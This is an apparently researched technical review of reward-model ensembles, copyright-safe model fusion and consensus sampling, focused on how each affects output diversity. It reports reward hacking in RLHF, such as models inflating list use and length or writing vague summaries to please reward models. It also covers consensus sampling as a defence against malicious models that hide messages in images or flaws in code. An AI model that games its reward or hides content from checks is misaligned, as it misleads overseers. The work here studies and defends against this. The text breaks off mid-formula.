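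These results support the claim that pessimism can replace part of the KL penalty, but they don't show what happens to diversity. In GX-Chen and colleagues' example, a model can give a familiar answer or a rarer, better one. With β at 0.2, the formula for the optimal policy gives the rarer answer a 34% chance. With β at 0.01 and the same rewards, the chance is almost 100%. The typical reply becomes less generic, but nearly everyone receives the same one, and entropy falls from 0.93 bits to almost zero. A large KL divergence from the reference model doesn't imply variety either. If a model always gives one answer that had a reference probability of 1 in 1,000, its KL divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, but its outputs don't vary.

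A higher reward can be a sign of lost variety. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that as reinforcement learning raised rewards by concentrating probability, the model's answers became steadily more alike.

### Habits that every reward model rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues used real data and reached a less favourable conclusion about ensembles. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed within each size. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, again with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models per size and task. They could then compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members came from the same run.

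The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they often chose different answers as the best of 16 new candidates. Two reward models from different pretraining runs did so 55% to 61% of the time, compared with 31% to 45% for two from the same run. Ensembles from different runs also gave better results in most tests. The table shows how often the best of 64 summaries, or the best of 32 dialogue replies, beat an answer from the language model before preference tuning, as judged by a larger reward model. All the ensembles in the table used five pretraining runs.

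| Rule | Summaries, smallest reward models | Summaries, largest | Dialogue, smallest | Dialogue, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 72.7% | 77.9% |
| Mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 75.2% | 81.6% |
| Median | 71.5% | 88.9% | 74.9% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 74.8% | 79.7% |
| Minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 74.1% | 79.2% |

Eisenstein and colleagues call the minimum inferior overall, but the differences are small. The minimum slightly beat the mean for summaries with the smallest reward models, trailed it by one to two and a half points in the other settings, and always beat a single reward model. Their full reinforcement learning results cover the other three ensemble rules but not the minimum.

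The researchers also looked for habits that reinforcement learning had exaggerated. In the dialogue task, about 50% of answers contained lists after tuning, while only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the comparison data did. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. When models were trained for factual consistency, their summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers. A short, vague summary makes fewer claims that a factuality model could find unsupported, so this is a clear case of a reward making text generic.

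The ensemble in these comparisons used the mean of its reward models' scores, so the results give no evidence that pessimism caused the blandness. They show that agreement among reward models did not prevent it. Models tuned with single members of the ensemble developed the same habits.

Taking the minimum would not necessarily have helped. If every reward model adds the same bonus to any answer with a list, the mean and the minimum both rise by that bonus and the variance stays the same. In the three-judge example, a two-point bonus turns the generic answer's 6, 6, 6 into 8, 8, 8. With β = 3, this multiplies its odds by 1.95 under the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty. Pessimism would help only if at least one reward model did not add the bonus. It might have helped with lists, because only three of the five single reward models produced a list rate near 50%. All five produced news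 summaries with fewer numbers, so there would have been less disagreement for a minimum to act on.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a more general version of this point. They write each judge's score as the answer's true quality plus an error. Adding some amount h to the quality and subtracting h from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so no one can tell from the scores alone whether an ensemble rates lists highly because they are useful or because all its members share a bias.

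Afrin and Shihab also calculate how much shared errors weaken an ensemble. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then

variance of the mean's error = σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J],

expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

If five judges have uncorrelated errors, each with variance σ², their average score has an error variance of 0.2σ² and their expected disagreement is 0.8σ². If the correlation is 0.9, the error variance rises to 0.92σ² and the disagreement falls to 0.08σ². The five judges are then only about as accurate as 1.1 independent ones, and a variance penalty has little disagreement to penalize. Afrin and Shihab recommend checking an ensemble against different kinds of outside evidence, such as an exact test of correctness and a separate judge. Style is harder to check this way because no exact test can determine whether a reader wanted a list.

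### Later ensembles

Running five reward models takes a lot of computation. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) attach three scoring layers to one shared network and take the minimum of their scores. In their experiments, this performed about as well as three separate reward models and needed less memory and training time. They prefer the minimum partly because it is simple, and partly because they think it suits errors from limited data better than the mean does. Eisenstein and colleagues ranked the rules differently, but they used other tasks and models, so the two studies don't show which rule is better in general. The comparison of pretraining runs suggests that sharing a network also makes the scoring layers more likely to share errors.

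Coste and colleagues asked whether ensembles would still help if developers kept collecting new comparisons during tuning. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeated rounds of data collection and retraining reduce overoptimisation by themselves, though the improvement levels off after about three rounds. That would leave less overoptimisation for an ensemble to correct.

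*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* dispenses with separate reward models. Its method, PEPO, trains several language models on separate parts of the comparison data using a cautious form of DPO. A tuned model implies a reward, because the formula for the optimum can be turned around to give r(y) = β log [p(y) / p₀(y)] plus a constant. PEPO takes the lowest reward that any of its models implies. Putting this minimum back into the formula cancels the reference model:

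p*(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(minᵢ rᵢ(y)/β) = minᵢ [cᵢ × pᵢ(y)],

where the constants cᵢ put the models' rewards on a common scale. Scoring by the lowest reward therefore amounts to keeping the lowest probability that any of the tuned models gives an answer, after this rescaling. An answer that only one model considers likely will have a low probability.

Ordinary DPO's win rates against the initial model rose during the first few passes through the data and then fell, while PEPO's rose and stayed up. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PEPO's best win rate was 76.1%, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two other pessimistic methods. Ensembles of two or three models were enough, and with two of the base models, larger ensembles did worse because each member had less data. The exact procedure could reject a very large share of candidate answers, so the main experiments used a faster approximation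 that works one token at a time.

*From Curiosity to Caution* tests the link between pessimism and familiarity more directly. It trains a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features, then uses the network's prediction error to penalize atypical answers. On school mathematics problems, choosing the best of 512 answers by reward alone gave 71.5% accuracy, compared with 81.1% for reward and penalty together. On BigBench-Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks, accuracy with reward alone fell to 1.7%, compared with 22.1% for ignoring the reward and choosing the most familiar of the 512 answers.

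Preferring familiar answers works well when a question has one right answer and the reward model is unreliable, but the same rule would favour the most conventional of 512 poems.

### Mistaken estimates and real differences between people

Coste and colleagues' simulation has one true preference, so every reversed label is a mistake. Real annotators can also disagree because they want different things. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) points out that standard reward modelling assumes all annotators share one reward function, which is false for a varied group.

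Without a record of who gave each label, it can be impossible to tell whether people disagree or some labels are wrong. Suppose that, for a pair of answers, 75% of people always prefer the generic one and 25% always prefer the distinctive one. The data would look the same if everyone preferred the generic answer and a quarter of the labels were wrong. In both cases, a reward model trained on the pooled labels learns to score the generic answer log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1 points, higher.

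With enough data, every reward model in the ensemble learns roughly the same lead for the majority's answer. Because their scores agree, taking the minimum or penalizing variance doesn't change the result, even though a quarter of the population prefers the distinctive answer that every model ranks second. If both answers start out equally likely, the distinctive one ends with a 25% chance when the KL penalty weight β is 1, 10% when it is 0.5, and less than 1 in 50,000 when it is 0.1. Pooling the labels causes this loss, and the lighter KL penalty that pessimism is supposed to allow would make it worse.

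The first experiment could not have revealed harm to a minority, because its gold model gives each answer one score for everyone. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons in the dialogue and Reddit tasks, so real differences in taste may have affected their results. But their evaluation also combined everyone's preferences into one verdict per comparison, so it would not have shown a loss for a minority.

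More data reduces estimation error but does not make people's tastes converge. Disagreement within an ensemble mainly reflects estimation error, although differences in taste can also contribute when data is scarce. In a method like PEPO, one member's share of the data may contain more comparisons from a minority than another's. The members would then disagree because they learned from different people, and the scoring rule would treat that difference as uncertainty about a single true reward.

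*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) tries to measure the second kind of disagreement separately. Its reward model predicts a range of values for each answer instead of a single score. The width of the range reflects hidden context, such as who made the comparison, rather than a shortage of data. A joke that half of people love and half dislike should keep a wide range however many comparisons the model learns from.

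Developers would still have to decide how to use that information. Subtracting the width from the score would penalise the joke because people disagree about it, while a max-min objective would prioritise the worst-served group. *Variational Preference Learning* instead infers a hidden variable from each person's own comparisons, so the same answer can score differently for different people.

### The missing measurement of diversity

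Neither of the two founding studies measured, in its main text or appendices, how much a model's answers to the same prompt differed under any of the rules. Later work on pessimistic reward models has mostly measured win rates, reward scores and accuracy. As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to directly compare output diversity with and without pessimistic scoring by a reward ensemble.

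The closest evidence on blandness and diversity in Coste and colleagues' study is a few sample answers. Asked for an analogy for cloud computing, the model tuned with a single reward model wrote a long, repetitive passage about the future of technology. Best-of-n selection with the variance penalty chose a comparison with a stack of pancakes. Reinforcement learning with the same penalty produced a comparison with a library, but repeated several times that users could reach their data quickly and easily. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the pessimistic methods all named Seattle-Tacoma but put it 10.7, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles away. These answers would score well on a count of specific details, although most of the distances must be wrong. There is only one answer per method for each question, so the samples can't show whether any method gives varied answers.

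Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the Reddit task, Eisenstein and colleagues drew five answers to each test prompt and measured how similarly different reward models ranked them. They could also have measured how much the five answers differed in meaning, which would have shown whether variety fell faster under some rules than others.

With best-of-n selection, an even simpler test would be to compare how likely each rule's chosen answers are under the reference model, p₀. For any distribution p, entropy equals the average of −log p₀(y) over its answers, minus KL(p ‖ p₀). The KL divergence depends almost entirely on n, so it is nearly the same for two rules that choose from the same number of long answers. Any difference in entropy must then come from the average log-probability of the chosen answers under p₀. If that average were 1 higher when selecting by the minimum than by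 the mean, the outputs would have 1 nat less entropy, which is equivalent to dividing the number of equally likely answers by about 2.7.

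## Keeping only the probability that two models share

PEPO takes a minimum over rewards, while a method for preventing copyright infringement takes the minimum directly over the models' probabilities. The second method can increase or reduce variety, and its effect is easy to calculate.

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word. To prevent this, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, split the data in two so that each copyrighted work falls in only one half. They train one model on each half and combine the two models' probabilities, q₁ and q₂:

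p(y) = min{q₁(y), q₂(y)} / Z, where Z = Σ min{q₁(y), q₂(y)}.

A model that was not trained on a particular novel is extremely unlikely to write a page of it by chance. The minimum of the two models' probabilities for that page is therefore almost zero, however well the other model has memorized it.

To sample from p, a developer can draw an answer y from the first model, keep it with probability min{1, q₂(y)/q₁(y)}, and otherwise draw again. This takes 1/Z attempts on average, though Kalai and colleagues' version can stop without returning an answer.

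### The near access-free guarantee

United States copyright law requires a plaintiff to show that the defendant had access to a work and produced something substantially similar. Vyas and colleagues therefore compare their model with a "safe" one that had no access to the work. They call a model k-near access-free if, for every copyrighted work C and every prompt, no answer is more than 2ᵏ times as likely under the model as under the safe model for C:

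log₂ [p(y) / safe_C(y)] ≤ k for every answer y.

The same limit applies to any set of answers, so the model's chance of writing something substantially similar to C is at most 2ᵏ times that of a model that never saw C.

When the data are split in two, the safe model for a work is the one trained on the half that doesn't contain it. The minimum of two probabilities is never larger than either, so p(y) ≤ qᵢ(y)/Z for both models, and the guarantee holds with k = log₂(1/Z). The normalising constant Z is the models' overlap, which equals 1 minus their total variation distance, TV = ½ Σ |q₁(y) − q₂(y)|. This follows because the smaller of two numbers a and b is (a + b − |a − b|)/2 and each model's probabilities sum to one. If the models share half their probability, k is 1 bit and the chance of copying a work is at most twice the safe model's.

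Vyas and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the combined model can depart from the originals:

TV(p, qᵢ) ≤ TV(q₁, q₂).

In the paper's example, two models are 0.01 apart because each spends 1% of its probability on reproducing text found only in its own training data. The combined model is about 0.01 from either of them and almost never copies that text. However, each original model was trained on only half the data, so the result doesn't limit how much the combined model loses compared with a model trained on all of it.

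The guarantee also doesn't rule out verbatim copying. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that a near access-free model can still enable it, because the definition covers one prompt at a time and assumes the prompt doesn't depend on the training data. A user could recover a work a few bits at a time over many prompts. With a specially constructed training algorithm, a single prompt containing only the work's unprotected ideas is enough to recover it. Cohen accepts that the method may still give useful protection in many natural settings.

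### Two examples with opposite results

Suppose a user asks two models to suggest a hobby. Both favour walking and cooking, and each has one unusual suggestion of its own.

| Suggestion | Model 1 | Model 2 | Smaller probability | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 57% |
| Cooking | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 43% |
| Beekeeping | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Bell-ringing | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0% |
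| Entropy | 1.57 bits | 1.57 bits | | 0.99 bits |

Dividing 0.4 and 0.3 by the overlap, 0.7, gives the final percentages. The combined model never produces either unusual hobby, so it is blander.

Now suppose that each model has memorised a different item and produces it half the time. Both models spread the other half of their probability evenly over the same eight items, giving each 1/16. Each model has an entropy of 2.5 bits. The minimum removes both memorised items and leaves the eight shared ones with probability 1/8 each, so entropy rises to 3 bits.

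In both examples, the combined model is exactly as far from each original as the originals are from each other, 0.3 for the hobbies and 0.5 for the memorised items. The limit on degradation therefore can't predict whether variety will rise or fall. A more useful calculation separates each model's own outputs from the shared ones. Let s be the share of probability that each model puts on its own outputs, H_own the entropy among those outputs, and H_shared the entropy among the outputs that both models produce in the same proportions. Taking the minimum then changes entropy by

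s × (H_shared − H_own) − h(s), where h(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s).

Variety rises only if a model's own outputs are more repetitive than the shared ones, with an entropy difference greater than h(s)/s. The difference is 0.99 bits for the hobbies, below the required 2.9, and 3 bits for the memorised items, above the required 2. If each model in the second example had spread its own half over eight unusual items instead of repeating one, it would have started with 4 bits of entropy, and taking the minimum would have lowered this to 3.

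With long texts, removing a memorised passage usually increases variety. If a model recites one passage 1% of the time, the threshold is about 8.1 bits, or 270 equally likely alternatives, and almost any request for a story allows more than that. A distinctive style, however, can produce as many texts as the shared style. H_own and H_shared are then about equal, so removing the style lowers entropy by about h(s).

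*Memory Dial* (2026) supports the assumption that memorised content is repetitive. Its training method has a setting that increases the pressure to memorise, and moving it from 0 to 1 raised the average word overlap between ten continuations of the same prompt from 0.372 to 0.528. The test used only eight prompts.

The apparent gain also depends on what the minimum is compared with. A service that sent each request to one of the two models at random would give answers with an entropy of 1.87 bits for the hobbies and 3 bits for the memorised items. Compared with that service, the minimum loses more variety in the first example and gains none in the second.

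### Experiments with images and web text

Vyas and colleagues' image experiment resembles the second example. They added many copies of two other pictures to CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training images, so that the copies made up about 2% of the enlarged set. They split this set in half, with the two pictures in different halves, and trained one image generator on the whole set and one on each half. All three generators used the same random noise during training, which made their outputs more alike and so increased their overlap.

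The researchers used a threshold instead of the pure minimum. They drew an image from the full model and rejected it if it was more than 2⁵⁰⁰ times as likely under that model as under either of the others. Even a threshold this high can catch copies, because they estimate that a model that had not seen a particular image would produce it with probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. The rule rejected 3.5% of images, all of them close copies of the two repeated pictures. None of 2,000 images from the filtered model was a copy.

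The researchers did not score the filtered images for quality or variety. But by the formula above, removing this 3.5% increases entropy if ordinary images have at least 6.3 bits more entropy than close copies of two pictures. Ordinary images are estimated to have thousands of bits, so variety almost certainly rose a little.

For language, Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of models with 125 million and 350 million parameters on separate parts of C4, a large collection of web pages. They applied the minimum one token at a time, because calculating Z over all possible texts is impractical. They measured loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the words people wrote.

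| Model size | Original models | Minimum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 3.87 | 3.78 | 3.70 |
| 350 million parameters | 3.20 | 3.16 | 3.13 |

The geometric mean, √(q₁q₂) divided by its normalising constant, satisfies a weaker version of the guarantee, which limits the average log-ratio instead of the largest one. Both rules improved on the original models. Vyas and colleagues remark that their method may even improve quality, possibly because combining two models averages out their errors.

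Loss rises sharply when a model gives almost no probability to words that people use, so these results are mild evidence against a general narrowing of vocabulary. However, the experiment did not include a model trained on both parts of the data, and such a model might have done better still. An average over web pages can also hide a large loss on rare material. Vyas and colleagues did not compare entropy before and after combining the models.

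### CP-Fuse

Taking the minimum token by token can fail to remove memorised text, because rescaling can bring the probabilities back close to those of the more confident model. Suppose one model has memorised a passage and gives its next word a probability of 0.999, while the other gives it 0.3. The minimum for that word is 0.3, and the minimums for all other words total at most 0.001. After rescaling, the memorised word has a probability of at least about 99.7%. If this happened at every step, the combined model would complete a 100-word passage about 72% of the time, even though the second model gives the whole passage a probability of about 10⁻⁵².

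Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, address this problem with CP-Fuse, which takes account of the text written so far. At each step, it chooses the next-token distribution p* that minimises the larger of two values, one for each model:

KL(p* ‖ qᵢ) + log [p(text so far) / qᵢ(text so far)].

The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities, with weights that change at every token. If the text so far is more likely under the first model, CP-Fuse gives the second more influence. It then draws the next token either from a mix that makes the whole text equally likely under both models, on average, or from the second model alone. A memorised passage quickly becomes much more likely under one model than the other, so it can't continue for long.

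To test CP-Fuse, Abad and colleagues fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on pairs of 3,000-example datasets, going through the data 50 times so that the models would memorise it. On abstracts of mathematics papers, a model trained on the first half reproduced exact passages from its training data, averaging about 1,400 characters in the worst 5% of its outputs. The token-by-token geometric mean reduced this average to 342 characters, and CP-Fuse to 56.

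Quality hardly changed. A language model judge gave CP-Fuse's stories an average fluency score of 2.17 out of 5, compared with 2.17 and 2.16 for the two original models. CP-Fuse solved 47% of the problems in the APPS programming test, and the originals solved 43% and 42%. On two other programming tests, the scores were within about one percentage point of each other.

None of these measures tracks variety. The main experiments also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token and so gives one answer per prompt. Abad and colleagues reached equivalent conclusions with random sampling, but they still scored each story on its own.

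An invented example in the same paper shows how such a rule could make content generic. Asked for a story about a young wizard and a powerful artifact, one model writes about Harry Potter and the other about Bilbo and the One Ring. The combined model's story has a young wizard, "a mysterious artifact" and foes from distant lands. It copies neither book, but it also contains no names. Vyas and colleagues note that US copyright does not protect names and short phrases, so a rule that removes them can cut more detail than the law requires.

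### Knowledge and styles found in only one half

The minimum treats a fact that only one model has learned the same way as a passage that only one model has memorised. Suppose a question has 100 possible answers. The informed model gives the right one a 90% chance and spreads the rest evenly, while the uninformed model gives every answer 1%. The minimum gives the right answer a 9% chance, and the geometric mean gives it 23%. Under the minimum, entropy rises from the informed model's 1.1 bits to 6.5 bits, but the added variety consists of wrong answers.

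A style can disappear for a similar reason. If several works share protected content, Vyas and colleagues suggest grouping them, for example by author, so that they all fall in the same half of the data. If one half contains everything a particular author wrote, the combined model will rarely use that author's style unless writers in the other half have a similar one, even though Vyas and colleagues stress that copyright doesn't protect style. If a work may appear in up to m places in the data, their general method uses m + 1 models and takes the minimum probability across them. Each model then learns from a smaller part of the data, and the combined model keeps only material that all of them have learned.

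*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence about which predictions depend on a single source. For each of three datasets, the researchers trained 400 small models on random quarters of the documents. They scored each document by how much more accurately models predicted its words if they had trained on it. A recipe scored 0.58, a report about a suspended student scored 0.28, and a notice about share options, one of many nearly identical notices, scored 0.04. The highest scores generally went to unconventional text, such as tables, passages in capitals and multilingual documents, followed by news of specific events.

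This suggests that taking the minimum would suppress specific details and keep formulaic text. Memorised text can be repetitive across answers to one prompt and still be the most distinctive material across many prompts. Removing a memorised recipe could therefore make answers to requests for it more varied while making the model's output as a whole more formulaic. The models had only about 112 million parameters and were trained on 60 passes over their data, so modern models may depend less on single documents.

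Widely repeated text has an advantage because both models learn it from copies in their halves of the data. This helps clichés and stock phrases survive and weakens the protection of famous works. Cohen reports that critics consider it infeasible to remove enough duplicates from modern-scale training data for the guarantee to work.

In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) tested CP-Fuse on pairs of models that differed greatly in knowledge. Each pair combined a large model trained on mixed sources, such as Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, with a small model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The researchers compared methods at settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two models. Across six pairs, web searches supported 18% to 37% of the claims in biographies written with CP-Fuse, compared with 48% to 56% for the researchers'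 own method. Their method also scored higher for fluency in every pair. The test was unfavourable to CP-Fuse, which assumes equally capable models, but it shows how much knowledge can be lost when only one model has it.

Anchored Decoding, a method from He and colleagues, limits the total KL divergence from the small model instead of requiring both models to support each output equally. Any divergence it doesn't use on easy tokens remains available for later ones. In the question with 100 possible answers, moving from the uninformed model's guesses to the informed model's probabilities uses about 5.5 bits. Reciting 100 words that each have only a 30% probability under the small model uses about 174 bits. A limit between these values would allow the model to state the fact but not recite the passage.

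The method works best if the largest differences between the models come from copying. He and colleagues measured the differences on 180 prompts from each of three groups: protected novels, requests for biographies, and recent story ideas from Reddit. Extreme differences were most common for the novels and rare for the other two groups, which suggests that the limit would not affect most facts and ordinary fiction. A distinctive style could still reach the limit in a long text, because small differences between the models at many words add up. He and colleagues scored fluency and factuality, which would not measure whether that style was lost.

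## Consensus sampling and declining to answer when models disagree

If we take the smaller of two models' probabilities for every answer, the results add up to less than one. Vyas and colleagues rescale them to add up to one, so the user always gets an answer. Kalai and colleagues leave the remaining probability unassigned, so their procedure, consensus sampling, sometimes returns no answer.

Consensus sampling is designed for harms that nobody can find by inspecting an output, such as a message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture or a concealed flaw in a long program. Unlike a person drawing a cat, a model can calculate how likely it was to produce a particular picture. If one model gives a picture a much higher probability than the others do, the picture may contain something that only that model put there.

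### How the algorithm works

A developer chooses k models, the number s of them assumed to be safe, and the largest number of attempts R. For each prompt, the algorithm does the following:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer y from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Return y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all k.
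4. If this fails, start again with a new draw. After R failed rounds, abstain.

When all the models give an answer the same probability, however small, the ratio is 1 and the answer always passes. A metaphor with a one-in-a-million chance under every model passes as easily as a cliché, so the rule penalises disagreement about an answer's probability rather than rarity.

The choice of s determines how many models must support an answer. The table covers the case of three models. It gives the chance that an answer passes once one of them has drawn it, assuming every model that can produce the answer gives it the same probability.

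| Models able to produce the answer | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Two | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| Three | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The chance that one round returns y is the chance of drawing it, which is the average of all k probabilities, times the ratio in step 3. The average of all k cancels, leaving the average of the s smallest. Adding this up over all answers gives Z, the chance that a round returns anything at all, so

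probability of abstaining = (1 − Z)ᴿ.

For any set of harmful answers, R rounds are at most R times as likely as one round to return one of them. This leads to the safety guarantee:

probability of a harmful answer ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models.

The guarantee holds even if nobody can define harm or knows which models are safe. Its weakness is the factor R, because each extra round makes abstention rarer but loosens the limit on risk. Kalai and colleagues therefore recommend the method for harms that a safe model would almost never cause. If a model has a 5% chance of giving in to a malicious prompt, a limit ten times as high is of little use.

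The two models in the earlier hobby example share 70% of their probability. With s = 1, Z is therefore 0.7, and the algorithm abstains 30% of the time with one round, 9% with two and 2.7% with three. When it does answer, its suggestions have the same probabilities as under the rescaled minimum for any R, so more rounds never make it suggest beekeeping or bell-ringing.

### Why a lone model's best answer is lost

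Kalai and colleagues accept losing "unique or seemingly superior outputs", and they explain why with the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards agency NIST approved for cryptography. They say it seemed the most elegant design available, until it emerged years later that the National Security Agency had built in a backdoor.

The guarantee makes this loss unavoidable. It must hold for every set of harmful answers, including one whose only member is a brilliant answer from a single model. If s of the models give that answer no probability, the limit on the probability of returning it is R × 0 = 0, so any method with the same guarantee must withhold it. Kalai and colleagues also prove that any procedure with a different output distribution must either abstain more often or have a worse limit on risk.

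A developer can recover some unusual answers by weakening the guarantee. One variant multiplies the ratio in step 3 by 2ᴸ, capping the result at 1. This also multiplies the limit on risk by 2ᴸ. Suppose the second model in the hobby example gives beekeeping a probability of 0.1% instead of zero, while the first still gives it 30%. Once drawn, the suggestion would normally pass 0.7% of the time. With L = 7, it would pass 85% of the time, but the limit on risk would be 128 times as high.

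### Why long texts rarely pass

Small differences between models add up over a long answer. The Bhattacharyya coefficient, a measure of how similar two distributions are, makes this easy to calculate:

BC(p, q) = Σ √(p(y) × q(y)).

The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no outcome in common. If one model uses a comma half the time and the other uses it 80% of the time, the coefficient for that choice is √(0.5 × 0.8) + √(0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.95. The smaller of two probabilities is never greater than the square root of their product, so the overlap of two models can't exceed their coefficient. When tokens are independent, the coefficient for a whole text is the product of the coefficients for its tokens.

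If two models have a coefficient of 0.95 at each of 200 independent tokens, their overlap is therefore at most 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.000035. With s = 1, fewer than one round in 28,000 would return an answer. Reducing abstention to 50% would take more than 19,000 rounds, and the limit on risk would grow by the same factor.

Kalai and colleagues argue that dependence between real tokens could keep overlap from shrinking as texts get longer. A good model will probably continue the punctuation style used in the first half of a text, even if it would have chosen another. If the models in the comma example chose once and kept to that choice, their overlap would stay at 0.7 however long the text became. Kalai and colleagues still regard low overlap as a crucial limitation, and cite Vyas and colleagues' finding that it occurs even between models trained by the same method.

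The few long texts that pass might be unusually predictable. A word to which both models give a probability near 1 hardly changes the ratio of their probabilities for the whole text, whereas their probabilities are more likely to differ for a surprising word. This would favour stock phrasing, although no published experiment appears to have compared the long texts that consensus sampling returns with those it rejects. Short, constrained answers, such as yes or no, a chemical formula or a name, are much more likely to pass than long texts.

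Kalai and colleagues suggest several ways to increase overlap. Developers could give one model different safety instructions, or have large models write short hints for a small, trusted model that produces the final answer. They could also train the large models to stay close to the small one. These methods all reduce abstention by making the sources more alike, and those built around a small model could give every answer that model's style and limitations. A system that rarely abstains could therefore be blander than one that often does.

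### The image experiment

The revised 2026 version of the paper tests consensus sampling on images from Janus-Pro-7B, an openly released image generator, with three sources and s = 2. Two sources used Janus to generate ordinary images, and the third used it to generate images that concealed a 20-digit number. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number, whereas choosing a source at random would return one a third of the time.

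| Rounds (R) | Abstention observed | Abstention expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 6% |

The expected rates follow from the algorithm, which draws an ordinary image two thirds of the time and accepts it with probability 3/4 (see the row for two supporting models in the earlier table), so Z is one half. The observed rates are consistent with the expected ones, but they come from only 30 prompts, so the true rate after four rounds could be as high as 12%.

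The two ordinary sources were the same model, so neither could produce a picture that the other couldn't, and the experiment can't show whether consensus sampling reduces variety. The accepted images had essentially the same distribution as ordinary Janus images, and the malicious source caused all the abstentions. Kalai and colleagues also simulated two slightly different safe sources, but these produced strings of 64 random bits, and the only difference was that each bit had a 50% chance of being 1 in one source and a 52% chance in the other. A test of blandness would need separately trained models with different styles.

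### Requiring several models to give the same answer

Agreement is easier to reach when only the final answers have to match. Liu (2026) had four models from different developers solve each problem once in *LLMs as a Jury* and compared their answers, ignoring differences in wording and reasoning. The tests covered school mathematics (GSM8K), competition problems (MATH-500, OlympiadBench and AIME), graduate science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU-Pro).

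| Test | Accuracy when always answering | Answered if all four agree | Accuracy of those | Answered if three agree | Accuracy of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% | 71.8% | 88.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 50.0% | 100% |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 20.0% | 100% | 40.0% | 100% |
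| GPQA | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% | 31.3% | 69.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% | 77.7% | 55.9% |

Requiring unanimity made the answers more accurate on every test, but it left most of the harder questions unanswered. On MATH-500, it withheld 75 answers, of which about 55 were right. On AIME 2024, it withheld 20 of 30, including 11 right ones. Accepting three matching answers out of four would have kept five of those 11 without letting any wrong answers through. Each of these questions has one right answer, so withholding answers reduced usefulness but not variety.

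MMLU-Pro doesn't fit the pattern, because its questions were harder for these models than those in AIME 2024, but the models agreed more often. Each question has only ten options, so models are likely to choose the same wrong one. All four models did so on 14.3% of the questions, and no agreement threshold can catch those errors.

The six unanimous mistakes on GPQA show how agreement can favour convention. Two were correct answers in an unexpected format, and Liu traced the other four to habits the models shared. In one case, all four models reported an energy per mole, as textbooks usually do, when the expected answer was per gram. In another, they linked a spectral line to the source most commonly associated with it.

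A system can also respond to disagreement by consulting more models instead of abstaining. Liu tried asking two models first and consulting two others only if the first two disagreed. This was as accurate as always using four models, and needed an average of 2.2 model calls per problem on MATH-500 and 3.2 on AIME 2024.

### Replacing abstention with a fallback answer

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, object that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful. They propose Reliable Consensus Sampling, which runs the same R rounds but records the rejected answers. If every round fails, it shortlists the answers that came closest to passing, up to s of them. It then scores each one by adding up the k − s largest probabilities the models give it, and returns the answer with the highest total.

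The simulations in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* used probabilities from three small Qwen models responding to harmful requests, with altered versions standing in for malicious models. Ordinary consensus sampling abstained in 72% of runs when safe models were in the majority, and in 83% when the malicious models worked together. The new method never abstained, and its "safe rate" in the first setting was 83%, versus 20% for ordinary consensus sampling.

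Most of that gap comes from how the researchers calculate the safe rate. It is the share of all runs that end with an answer from a safe model, so every abstention lowers it. Among runs that ended with an answer, ordinary consensus sampling drew about 72% from safe models, which is much closer to 83%. The safe rate also doesn't account for what the answers contain, so a harmless reply from a malicious model counts as a failure. The new method had a clearer advantage when the malicious models worked together, with 68% of its answers coming from safe models, compared with about 9% for ordinary consensus sampling.

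Answering every time adds a term to the limit on risk:

R × average risk of the safe models + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ,

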